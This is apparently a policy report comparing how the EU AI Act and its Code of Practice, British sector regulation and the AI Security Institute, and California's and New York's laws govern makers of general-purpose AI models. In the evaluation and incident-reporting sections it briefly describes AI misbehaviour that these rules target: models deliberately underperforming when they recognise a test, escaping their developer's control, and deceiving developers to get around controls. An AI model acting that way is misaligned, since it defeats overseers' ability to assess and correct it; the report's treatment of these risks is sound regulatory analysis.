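When the European Commission first explained the upper tier, it said that a handful of companies developed such models. There is no reliable current count of the models. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) reports more than 30 above 10²⁵ FLOP in May 2026, but the site got the figure second-hand and grades the evidence as weak. It is clearer that the number is growing. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

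The Act's negotiators chose the threshold in 2023 to single out the most advanced models, but models have advanced since then. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany want a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also support a revision. California's law uses a threshold ten times as high.

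An outdated threshold burdens the Commission as well as companies. The legal test is still whether a model matches the most advanced ones. If more models pass 10²⁵ FLOP without matching them, more providers have a good case for an exemption, and the Commission must examine each case separately.

Raising the threshold would not help with models that are more capable than their compute suggests, such as those made by distillation. Suppose a developer has the 405-billion-parameter model generate a trillion tokens of text, then trains an 8-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens that include this text. Generating the text takes about 8 × 10²³ FLOP and training the student about 7 × 10²³, which together come to 15% of the threshold. The 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher do not count, because the Commission's guidelines expressly exclude the training of parent models. The student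 will probably not equal its teacher, but it may be much better than other models with the same official compute figure, and it may have picked up some of the teacher's mistakes.

The threshold also leaves out compute used after release. Many models now give better answers if they first work through a problem at length, and a provider can allow ten times as much compute per answer without raising the training total. The threshold does cover the extra training that teaches a model to do this.

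The Commission concedes in its guidelines that training compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but considers it the most suitable one at present. Compute has a practical advantage because providers can work it out with simple arithmetic before training starts, whereas test results come later and depend on the choice of test. For models that the threshold misses, the Commission points to designation. It has acknowledged that a model below the threshold may pose systemic risk through "reach, scalability, or scaffolding" (scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). More recently, it wrote that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive" when it considers a designation.

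Using a simple rule for the obvious cases and deciding the rest individually is reasonable in principle. It works only if the Commission makes those individual decisions, and so far there is little evidence that it does so for models that use modest compute but that many firms depend on.

The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the whole law, and it planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. Bertuzzi reported that by April 2026 it had still not committed to one. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026 did not change the threshold, and the Commission's website still gave it as 10²⁵ in Article 51 in late November. A higher threshold would release some providers from the heavier duties, but it would not change anything for the 70-billion-parameter model or the 5,000 companies that build on it.

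## What the EU requires of the companies that make the models

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and follow EU copyright law. If the model poses a systemic risk, the provider must also test it for dangers, reduce them, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider and, in extreme cases, have a model taken off the market.

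### Duties of every provider

*Article 53* of the AI Act gives model providers four main duties. A provider must write technical documentation that explains how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. It has to share this documentation only if asked by a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises model providers. It must prepare separate information for companies that want to build products on the model. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and must detect and respect notices from rights holders that exclude their works from data mining. Finally, it must publish a summary of the content it used for training, following a template from the AI Office.

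The copyright duty covers any model on the EU market, wherever it was trained, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024). A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, according to *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024), a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

Much of the practical detail is in the Code of Practice, which is voluntary. Independent experts drafted it for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes a standard form on which signatories record a model's design, data sources, computing power and energy use. They keep this documentation for at least ten years and have 14 days to supply the relevant part when a company that builds on the model asks for it. The copyright chapter deals mostly with programs that collect text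 from the web. These must not bypass paywalls and must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner tells such programs what not to access.

Besides their use for copyright, the public summaries could, if they are detailed enough, show researchers which sources two models have in common, and so where the models might share errors.

### What a builder can do with Annex XII

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum information that a model's provider must give downstream providers. It covers the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of product it can go into, the acceptable use policy, the licence, the release date, and the model's architecture and number of parameters. It also covers technical details for integration, such as the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and information about the training, testing and validation data, including where the data came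 from and how the model's provider selected it.

The company in the first section that makes a dictation tool for hospitals could use this list to rule out models. If the acceptable use policy forbids medical uses, or the licence forbids resale, the company can reject the model without checking further. The maximum input size determines whether the model can process a long consultation at once. If the training data came almost entirely from American sources, the company would know to test the model with Scottish and Nigerian doctors before selling the tool to their hospitals.

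Annex XII does not list test results, error rates or known faults. The provider's evaluation results go into the separate documents for the authorities. The provider must keep its information up to date, but Annex XII does not require it to warn anyone before changing the model or switching it off.

A builder could still argue that it is owed more than the list. Article 53 also requires that the information give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. A company could hardly understand a model's limitations without knowing how often it makes errors. The provider can reply that the same article protects its trade secrets, and no court has yet decided how much it may withhold on that ground.

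The hospital is in a weaker position, because the law requires the model's maker to inform the companies that build the model into a product. To find out whether its two dictation tools run on the same model, the hospital has to ask the companies that sold them.

### The exemption for open-source models

Providers of open-source models do not have to prepare either set of documents, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must release the model under a free licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute it, and must publish the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. Publishing the weights under a licence that forbids modification would not be enough.

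The open-source exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. For other models, it removes the builder's right to information. If the 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section were open-source, none of the 5,000 companies building on it could demand the Annex XII documents. They could examine the weights, but they could not learn from them where the training data came from or which tests the developer ran.

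### Added duties for models with systemic risk

Article 55, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, adds four more duties:

- evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level
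- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack

This text does not specify which risks a company should look for, how much risk is too much or what counts as undue delay. The Code's chapter on safety and security covers most of these points, at least for providers that sign it. It is the longest of the three chapters and, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, goes far beyond what companies were doing at the time.

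### One model under the Code

The full text is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Suppose the provider of the 405-billion-parameter model in the previous section has signed the Code, has told the Commission that the model will pass the compute threshold, and is about to begin training it.

**The framework.** Within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release, the provider must finalize a Safety and Security Framework covering all its models with systemic risk. The framework defines levels of danger, describes the safeguards for each level, and estimates when a future model will exceed the highest level reached so far. It also states when during training the provider will run quick tests. The provider sends the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days.

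The framework has to specify who is responsible for what. The simplest way to comply is to put a board committee in charge of oversight and assign risk monitoring to an executive who does not also run research or products. This part of the Code has evidently been hard to apply, since in October 2026 the Commission published a legal analysis of it, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), with a checklist.

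**Identifying the risks.** Every signatory must assess four risks, whatever its model is for:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons, or makes an attack or accident much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large and sophisticated attacks on computer systems, including those that run critical infrastructure.
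- **Harmful manipulation:** the model distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers, for example through personalised persuasion.

All four are dangerous abilities or forms of misbehaviour. None concerns what happens to firms when a model they depend on fails. A later section discusses how much that matters.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. The Code suggests considering, among others, risks to critical sectors, economic security and non-discrimination. Its list of possible sources of risk includes unreliable performance, discriminatory bias and the number of people who use the model, whether directly or through other companies' products. A conscientious provider could therefore conclude that the dependence of a thousand hospitals on its model is a systemic risk. But the Code keeps the Act's condition that the risk be specific to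 the most advanced capabilities, which gives a provider that would rather leave this risk out a defensible reason to do so.

**Evaluation.** For each risk, the provider writes scenarios of how the harm might occur and then tests the model. The testers must try at least as hard as a real attacker would to bring out the model's abilities, and they must guard against the model deliberately doing badly when it recognises a test. They need access to a version with as few safeguards as possible. According to the Code, 20 business days is enough for most evaluations.

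Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or the provider looked early for qualified testers and found none. A provider that found none must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to go ahead.

The provider then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. It can use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

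The provider compares the test results with the levels in its framework. For the four compulsory risks, these levels must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must describe abilities the model does not yet have. For example, a framework might have three levels for cyber offence: explaining known attacks, carrying them out unaided, and finding new flaws in well-defended systems. The provider must leave a safety margin, so if tests put the model at the second level but close to the third, the provider must consider whether a better test would have put it at the third.

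A signatory may continue developing a model, or release it, only if it finds each risk and the overall risk acceptable. The signatory decides what "acceptable" means, but it must define its risk levels beforehand. CSET considers this a safeguard because it stops companies from relaxing the levels when a launch is due. However, a signatory can revise its framework at any time, provided that it records what it changed and why and sends the new version to the AI Office. The safeguard therefore depends on the Office noticing and objecting when a company loosens its standard.

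**Mitigation.** In this example, a model at the second level is acceptable under the framework only with certain safeguards. The provider might train the model to refuse requests for help with attacks, filter its inputs and outputs, or give vetted customers access first. The safeguards must withstand attempts to defeat them and suit the way the provider distributes the model. A filter on the provider's servers is of no use once people can download the weights. After adding the safeguards, the provider repeats the assessment.

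**Security.** A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of those filters. The provider must therefore be able to withstand at least a team of about ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend, as well as disloyal insiders and any other attackers it expects. It must keep a register of every stored copy of the weights, encrypt the weights and limit who can access them. These duties end when the provider publishes the weights. They do not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since stealing it would gain a thief little.

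The last step is for the provider to send the AI Office a Model Report. The report explains in detail why the provider considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It also describes how the provider expects people to use the model and includes the evaluation results, with at least five random examples from each relevant test. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale. The provider may send it up to 15 business days late if it has already sent a shorter version that justifies accepting the risks and the Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

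So the AI Office may not see the case for releasing a model until the day of its release, though it will already have seen the provider's framework. The provider does not need the Office's permission to release the model. The public will probably see less than the Office, because a signatory has to publish summaries of its framework and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to deal with systemic risks. CSET criticised the chapter for this.

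After release, the provider must monitor the model's behavior and update the report if the case for releasing it no longer holds. If a planned change to the model would undermine that case, the provider must repeat the full assessment before customers get the new version. For its most capable models, the provider must normally send an update every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong.

### Reporting serious incidents

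The Code turns "without undue delay" into four deadlines, depending on the harm.

| Harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

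A signatory must report an incident even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. The first report covers what happened, who was hurt, how the model was involved and what the company is doing about it. While the incident remains unresolved, it must send an update at least every four weeks. It must also submit a final report analysing the root cause within 60 days after the incident ends.

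The deadlines run from when the provider learns that its model was involved, which may be long after the harm. If an error in a general-purpose model corrupted the notes in the first section's hospitals and a patient died, the provider would have ten days to report it, but the clock might not start until somebody had traced the error through three other companies. Signatories to the Code agree to tell builders and users how to report incidents to them, which is meant to shorten this delay.

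The table does not cover outages well. If a model went down and a thousand hospitals lost their record systems for a day, the disruption would be serious, but it might not count as "irreversible" because it would end when the model came back. In that case, the provider would have to report the outage only if it had injured or killed someone or caused one of the other harms.

### Who has signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha and LINAGORA. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety chapter. TechInformed counted more than 25 signatories in the weeks after publication, so a few seem to have left the list since.

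Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. According to TechInformed, the company called it too restrictive and claimed that it was taking Europe "down the wrong path", while xAI criticised the chapters it rejected for "overreach". No Chinese company had signed at that point, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is on the Commission's list of signatories now.

The number of signatures is a poor measure of the Code's coverage, since many signatories make no model with systemic risk. Among the providers that do, most have signed the Code and are applying it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work follows the Code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

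A company that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties. Under Articles 53 and 55, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", and the Commission judges whether they are adequate. Meta therefore has to show that it evaluates its most powerful models, controls their risks, reports incidents and keeps the models secure, but it can choose its own methods. xAI has to show in the same way that it meets its duties on documentation and copyright. CSET expects the Commission to use the Code as a guide to how thorough those other methods should be, which would limit how much a company gains by not signing.

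The European Commission promises companies that sign the Code more trust, and it must take their commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. The Act reserves a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators assume a company complies with the law, for companies that meet European harmonised standards, which are formal technical standards that the Commission requests. CSET says that signatories get this presumption too, but under the Act, providers may "rely on" a code to demonstrate compliance until such a standard exists, so signatories still have to show that they comply.

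### Powers since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Under the Act, it can now request information from the companies (*Article 91*), evaluate their models (*Article 92*), request corrective measures (*Article 93*) and impose fines (*Article 101*).

The Commission can require a provider to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, the AI Office can evaluate the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can also do so to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it can bring in independent experts.

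*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect in August, lets the European Commission demand a model's source code, its weights and the same access that the provider's own employees have. It grants these powers because testing a model through the interface customers use would not reveal much about its inner workings or how it behaves without its filters. The Commission can also have the provider switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

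If the Commission finds a problem with a model, Article 93 lets it "request" that the provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores a request can be fined, so these requests are in effect orders. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", but a recall, which is far more drastic, need only be "necessary and appropriate". Article 93 also makes no provision for businesses that rely on the model, such as a notice period before it becomes unavailable.

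The Commission may discuss the problem with the provider before making a request. If the provider then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter.

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this in an emergency, when there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and it needs only preliminary evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention interim measures, so a provider whose launch was blocked might well challenge the power in court.

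The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for giving false or incomplete information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a request under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion therefore risks up to €600 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million, which is 15% of turnover for a company with €100 million.

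Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must normally act within five years of the offence, but each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission has opened a channel for downstream providers to report a model provider that breaks the rules. A dictation company that never received its Annex XII documents could use it, and if the complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission would have to hear the company's views before closing them. The AI Office also supervises products that a model's provider builds on its own model, so OpenAI answers to the Office for both ChatGPT and the models inside it. National authorities supervise most products that other companies build on those models.

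The Commission intends to use its formal powers sparingly. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first tool and may use the formal powers when the dialogues are "not sufficient".

### Older models and the Digital Omnibus

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm WSGR. These models include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter named in July 2025 as examples of what the chapter was for. More capable models have since been released, but a company whose product still runs on an older model may have to wait until 2027 for the documents that buyers of newer models can already demand.

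The Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, barely changed the duties of model providers. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks every passage that the Omnibus added or changed, and it marks none in Article 53 or Articles 91 to 93. WSGR found that the package did not affect the start of enforcement. Model providers that also sell products that generate text, images, audio or video did get a little more time, until 2 December 2026, to add machine-readable labels to the output of products that were on the market before August.

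The Omnibus has a larger indirect effect because it postponed the main requirements for high-risk uses of AI. The requirements for uses such as screening job applicants or scoring credit now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. For now, the Act's requirements fall mainly on models, whereas the Commission's original proposal regulated uses and hardly touched models. A company that sells a credit-scoring tool can already demand the information about the underlying model that it needs to meet its own duties under the Act, but most of those duties will not apply until December 2027.

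## The British approach: sector regulators and government testing

Like the European Commission's 2021 proposal, Britain's approach initially focused on the uses of AI, and it mostly still does. Britain has no law for general-purpose models. Existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields, and a government institute tests the most advanced models with their developers' consent.

### Why regulate the use

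Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set out its approach in a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), which has a section headed "Regulating the use – not the technology". The government argued that a chatbot sorting customer queries for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar chatbot that helps to diagnose patients. It also did not want to label a whole sector high-risk, because even in critical infrastructure, some uses of AI, such as checking machinery for superficial scratches, can be fairly harmless.

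France, Germany and Italy made much the same argument in the AI Act negotiations later that year. The white paper also said that regulators should consider the benefits lost by not using AI, which can be large in health care and heavy industry. A medical regulator can weigh those lost benefits against the risk of a particular diagnostic tool, but a regulator of general-purpose models can hardly do so, because the balance differs for each use.

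The government left oversight of AI to existing regulators because it believed that they knew their sectors best and that a new AI regulator would "introduce complexity and confusion". It gave them five principles to apply: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way for people to contest decisions. The principles have no legal force. The government expected to pass a law requiring regulators to have regard to them, unless it found that regulators were already doing so. The white paper says this first stage creates no new rights or routes to redress.

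The government made the case for testing in its February 2024 response to its consultation, also titled *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Ministers wrote that their first problem was that nobody fully understood what the most powerful models could do. A statute passed at that stage might require the wrong things or "quickly become out of date", whereas testers can change their tests whenever a new model appears. The AI Act's compute threshold gives this argument some support, since governments and experts were calling for the threshold to be revised within two years of the Act's adoption.

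### What the government conceded in 2024

The response kept the white paper's approach for the large majority of AI systems but made an exception for highly capable general-purpose ones. It acknowledged that "a single feature or flaw in one model" might cause harm across the whole economy, giving the example of a biased model used in both health care and recruitment. Such models do not fit within any one regulator's remit. Many regulators struggle to enforce their rules against the companies that design and train the models, and the organisations that use the models "may not be well placed to identify, assess, or mitigate the risks". Supporters of the AI Act's rules for models had made almost the same argument a year earlier.

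The UK government therefore set out a case for binding duties on the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It suggested identifying those models by their training compute and by tests of their capabilities, and adjusting the thresholds as the technology advances. The duties might cover openness about training data, risk management and corporate governance. The government considered voluntary commitments sufficient for the time being, but noted that companies were competing intensely and that their commercial incentives might not always match the public good. It expected every country to need legislation eventually.

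It also listed conditions for legislating. Existing safeguards and legal powers would have to be inadequate. Ministers would have to doubt that all the relevant companies would keep their voluntary promises, and they would need measures that reduced the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. With so many conditions, a government that wants to delay legislation can usually find one that has not been met.

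### One fault, three regulators

Suppose a model leaves out important details when it summarises text by people whose first language is not English. A bank uses a product built on the model to assess loan applications, a hospital uses another to sort patients' messages by urgency, and an employer uses a third to shortlist candidates.

The Financial Conduct Authority would deal with the bank under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. Its rules require banks to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a bank remains responsible for work it hands to a supplier. The authority can make the bank pay for an independent review, restrict the bank's activities or fine it. It does not ordinarily supervise the model's maker, which is not a financial firm. However, separate rules for critical third parties, covered in a later section, can apply to some suppliers.

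In England the Care Quality Commission inspects hospitals under the Health and Social Care Act 2008, and can warn this hospital or impose conditions on it. Software that ranks patients by urgency is probably a medical device. If so, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can act against the company that sells it and, if necessary, order the software off the market. That company is the legal manufacturer because it sells the software under its own name for a medical purpose. The maker of a general-purpose model has normally declared no medical purpose for it, so these rules do not cover the maker.

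A rejected job applicant could take the employer to a tribunal under the Equality Act 2010, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission could investigate. The 2024 response describes a very similar case, in which a fictional accountancy firm, Count Your Pennies Ltd, buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign model trained on biased employment records. The law commonly holds the last company in the chain liable, in this case the accountancy firm, and in limited circumstances the company that sold it the tool. The UK government worried that the companies most able to prevent the harm would have no incentive to do so, and that firms like Count Your Pennies would avoid AI altogether.

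The data protection regulator comes closest to having authority over the model's developer. All three products process personal data, and the UK GDPR, the UK's version of the EU's data protection law, applies to some foreign companies. The regulator could, for example, investigate how a developer used people's records in training. But its powers concern the handling of personal data, and a model can summarise badly even if its developer handled that data lawfully.

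The bank, the hospital and the employer might each end up with a safer product, or no product at all, while the model stays the same. The white paper promised central monitoring of AI risks across the economy. This might reveal that the three cases have a common cause, but it would not compel anyone to repair the model. EU countries also have laws on banking, medical devices and discrimination, so the difference is that the AI Act adds an authority with power over the model's provider.

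### The AI Security Institute

The government set up the institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It grew out of a taskforce with an initial budget of £100 million. The AI minister told Parliament in October that it now has more than 100 technical specialists (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

The institute relies on companies' promises for access to models. Around the time of Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading companies pledged to give it priority access to their systems. Its staff test models before and after release. According to the 2024 response, they assess dangerous capabilities, the safety and security of systems, and effects on society. They do not certify any model as "safe", because the government doubted that existing methods could justify such a verdict.

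Two OpenAI tools recently broke the institute's hardest hacking test in five hours, according to *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026). This result is useful even to a hospital or an electricity company that has never bought anything from OpenAI, since it indicates what attackers may soon be able to do.

If the testers find something dangerous, they discuss remedies with the developer and inform the rest of government. Unlike the European Commission, they cannot compel a developer to give them access to a model. They also cannot order repairs or delay a release.

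The institute's work is better suited to finding dangerous abilities and weak safeguards than to finding everyday mistakes. The model that garbles some people's writing could fail every attempt to hack a power station, and so appear safe, while still misleading the bank and the hospital. The institute could look for such mistakes, since its remit includes effects on society, but it would need the developer's cooperation to examine the model before release and to get it repaired. Sector regulators are more likely to notice the harm, but they mostly have no power over the developer. A shared mistake can therefore go uncorrected even if the institute and the regulators both do their jobs well.

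### The promised AI bill

In its 2024 response, the government promised an update on duties for developers by the end of that year. Labour won the general election in July, and the new government said in its first King's Speech, which lists planned laws, that it would seek legislation for the developers of the most powerful models. It has not introduced such a bill.

By October 2026 ministers sounded more worried. Narayan told Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks. He announced work on how to respond when AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, cause serious harm. A taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance and reporting directly to the prime minister is leading the wider programme. In the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published the same day, Narayan promised to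 "legislate wherever necessary". He also asked companies not to release systems they could not adequately control, though this is not currently a legal requirement.

*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government was still struggling to agree on how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Later that month, the government proposed adding a clause to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that might cover some model makers as critical suppliers. A later section discusses this clause.

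On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to have the most advanced models independently tested before release. Days earlier, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for testing before release to become the norm. Reynolds's decision means Britain is ending 2026 without the law that one government said would eventually be needed and its successor said it would seek.

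### Access that depends on goodwill

Critics have long objected that companies can withdraw their cooperation whenever they like. In 2024, a committee of MPs found that the institute had been unable to test some developers' models before release, Rowe reported in *MPs on AI*. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that had broken the agreement made at the Bletchley summit by refusing these tests. One of the government's own conditions for legislating was doubt that every company would keep its promises, and on this evidence that condition was arguably already met.

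*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is the fullest recent criticism. The committee praises the institute's work as invaluable but finds that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action by a company when its own safety assessment differs from the institute's. The last of these matters most, because a test is of limited use if the developer can disregard a bad result. The committee lists ten gaps, including the lack of a legal right to access models, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a model's deployment.

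The government's account shows how uncertain the access is. Narayan said that officials had spent several weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release. The effort succeeded, and the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon by October, but the outcome depended on the US government as well as the companies.

Reynolds, by contrast, saw this dependence as a reason against legislating. He told the BBC that if Britain passed a law and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result, it would have nobody to apply the rules to. He said no single country could pass such a law on its own. Constantin reports that officials also fear the institute could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator. The Commons committee accepts part of the premise, noting that most of the leading developers are based in the US and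 China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction.

There is a little evidence on whether regulation drives models away. According to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, the Centre for the Governance of AI found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. Smith cites the figures as a warning against the British clause. Regulation may have caused some of the delays, but the UK's rate was 7% without any law for models, and the EU's extra four percentage points could have other causes. The great majority of models reached the EU on time despite the AI Act. Companies might be readier to skip Britain because it is a much smaller market, so the European figures do not establish how they would respond to the British clause.

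The committee's chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Legally it can, and the EU has done so for its own market. Reynolds worries that a company might respond by not selling in Britain. For a hospital that has built its record-keeping around one of these models, losing the model that way would do as much damage as an outage and last longer.

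## The American approach: state disclosure laws and an unsettled federal policy

Most of the companies whose models Britain fears losing are American. Congress has passed no law for general-purpose models, but California has one in force and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The federal government has tried to stop states from passing such laws and has relied mostly on voluntary agreements.

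### What each side wants

California's legislators gave their reasons for Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in its opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They found that the major developers already published safety plans voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. The legislators wanted the government to hear promptly about dangerous incidents, and they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies whose models lag behind the best. They accepted that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, and that another law might then be needed.

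The Trump administration has seen state laws as an obstacle. It worried that overregulation would discourage AI development, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, says expensive rules favour large companies, which can afford them, over start-ups.

Some company leaders and members of Congress think disclosure is not enough and want a federal body that can test models and stop the dangerous ones. Until recently, many proposals for federal rules would also have overridden state laws, so a person could support federal regulation while opposing SB 53.

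### Who has to comply

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, but complained that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the official code, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Illinois has also enacted a law on safety plans and incident reports, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

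The California and New York laws cover "frontier models", which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The count includes later fine-tuning by the developer. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer, but most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

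The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections is in the EU's upper tier but does not count as a frontier model under California's and New York's laws. It would have qualified only if its developer had trained it on about 41 trillion tokens instead of 15.6 trillion. The 70-billion-parameter model, on which 5,000 companies had built products, falls short of the states' threshold by a factor of 16.

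From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change these definitions. The statute's list of factors it should consider includes thresholds used elsewhere, how simple a definition is to apply, and whether developers can tell before training that a model will qualify, but not how many people or firms rely on a model.

### What they must publish

A large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the risks of models that the company uses only internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's controls. The developer must review the framework every year and, within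 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

Frontier developers must also publish a transparency report by the time they release a new frontier model. The report must state the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. Companies may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

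The American public may therefore see more than the European public, because the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where systemic risks make that necessary. But the AI Act gives companies that build on a model a right to information about it, which neither American law does.

Neither law sets a minimum level of safety. A developer complies by publishing a framework and following it, however lax it is, and can be fined for breaking it, so a cautious lawyer might advise promising less. Publication partly offsets this incentive, because rivals, journalists and customers can compare developers' frameworks. New York's wording is slightly more demanding than California's. It requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, whereas California requires a description of how it "approaches" each one.

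### Catastrophic risk and incident reports

Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
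- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaping the control of its developer or user

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, and neither does harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The second is theft of a model's weights, or unauthorised access or changes to them, that leads to death or injury. The third is loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury. The fourth, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

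The table compares the rest of SB 53 with the amended RAISE Act, as the New York State Senate published it in bill form.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after having good reason to believe it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
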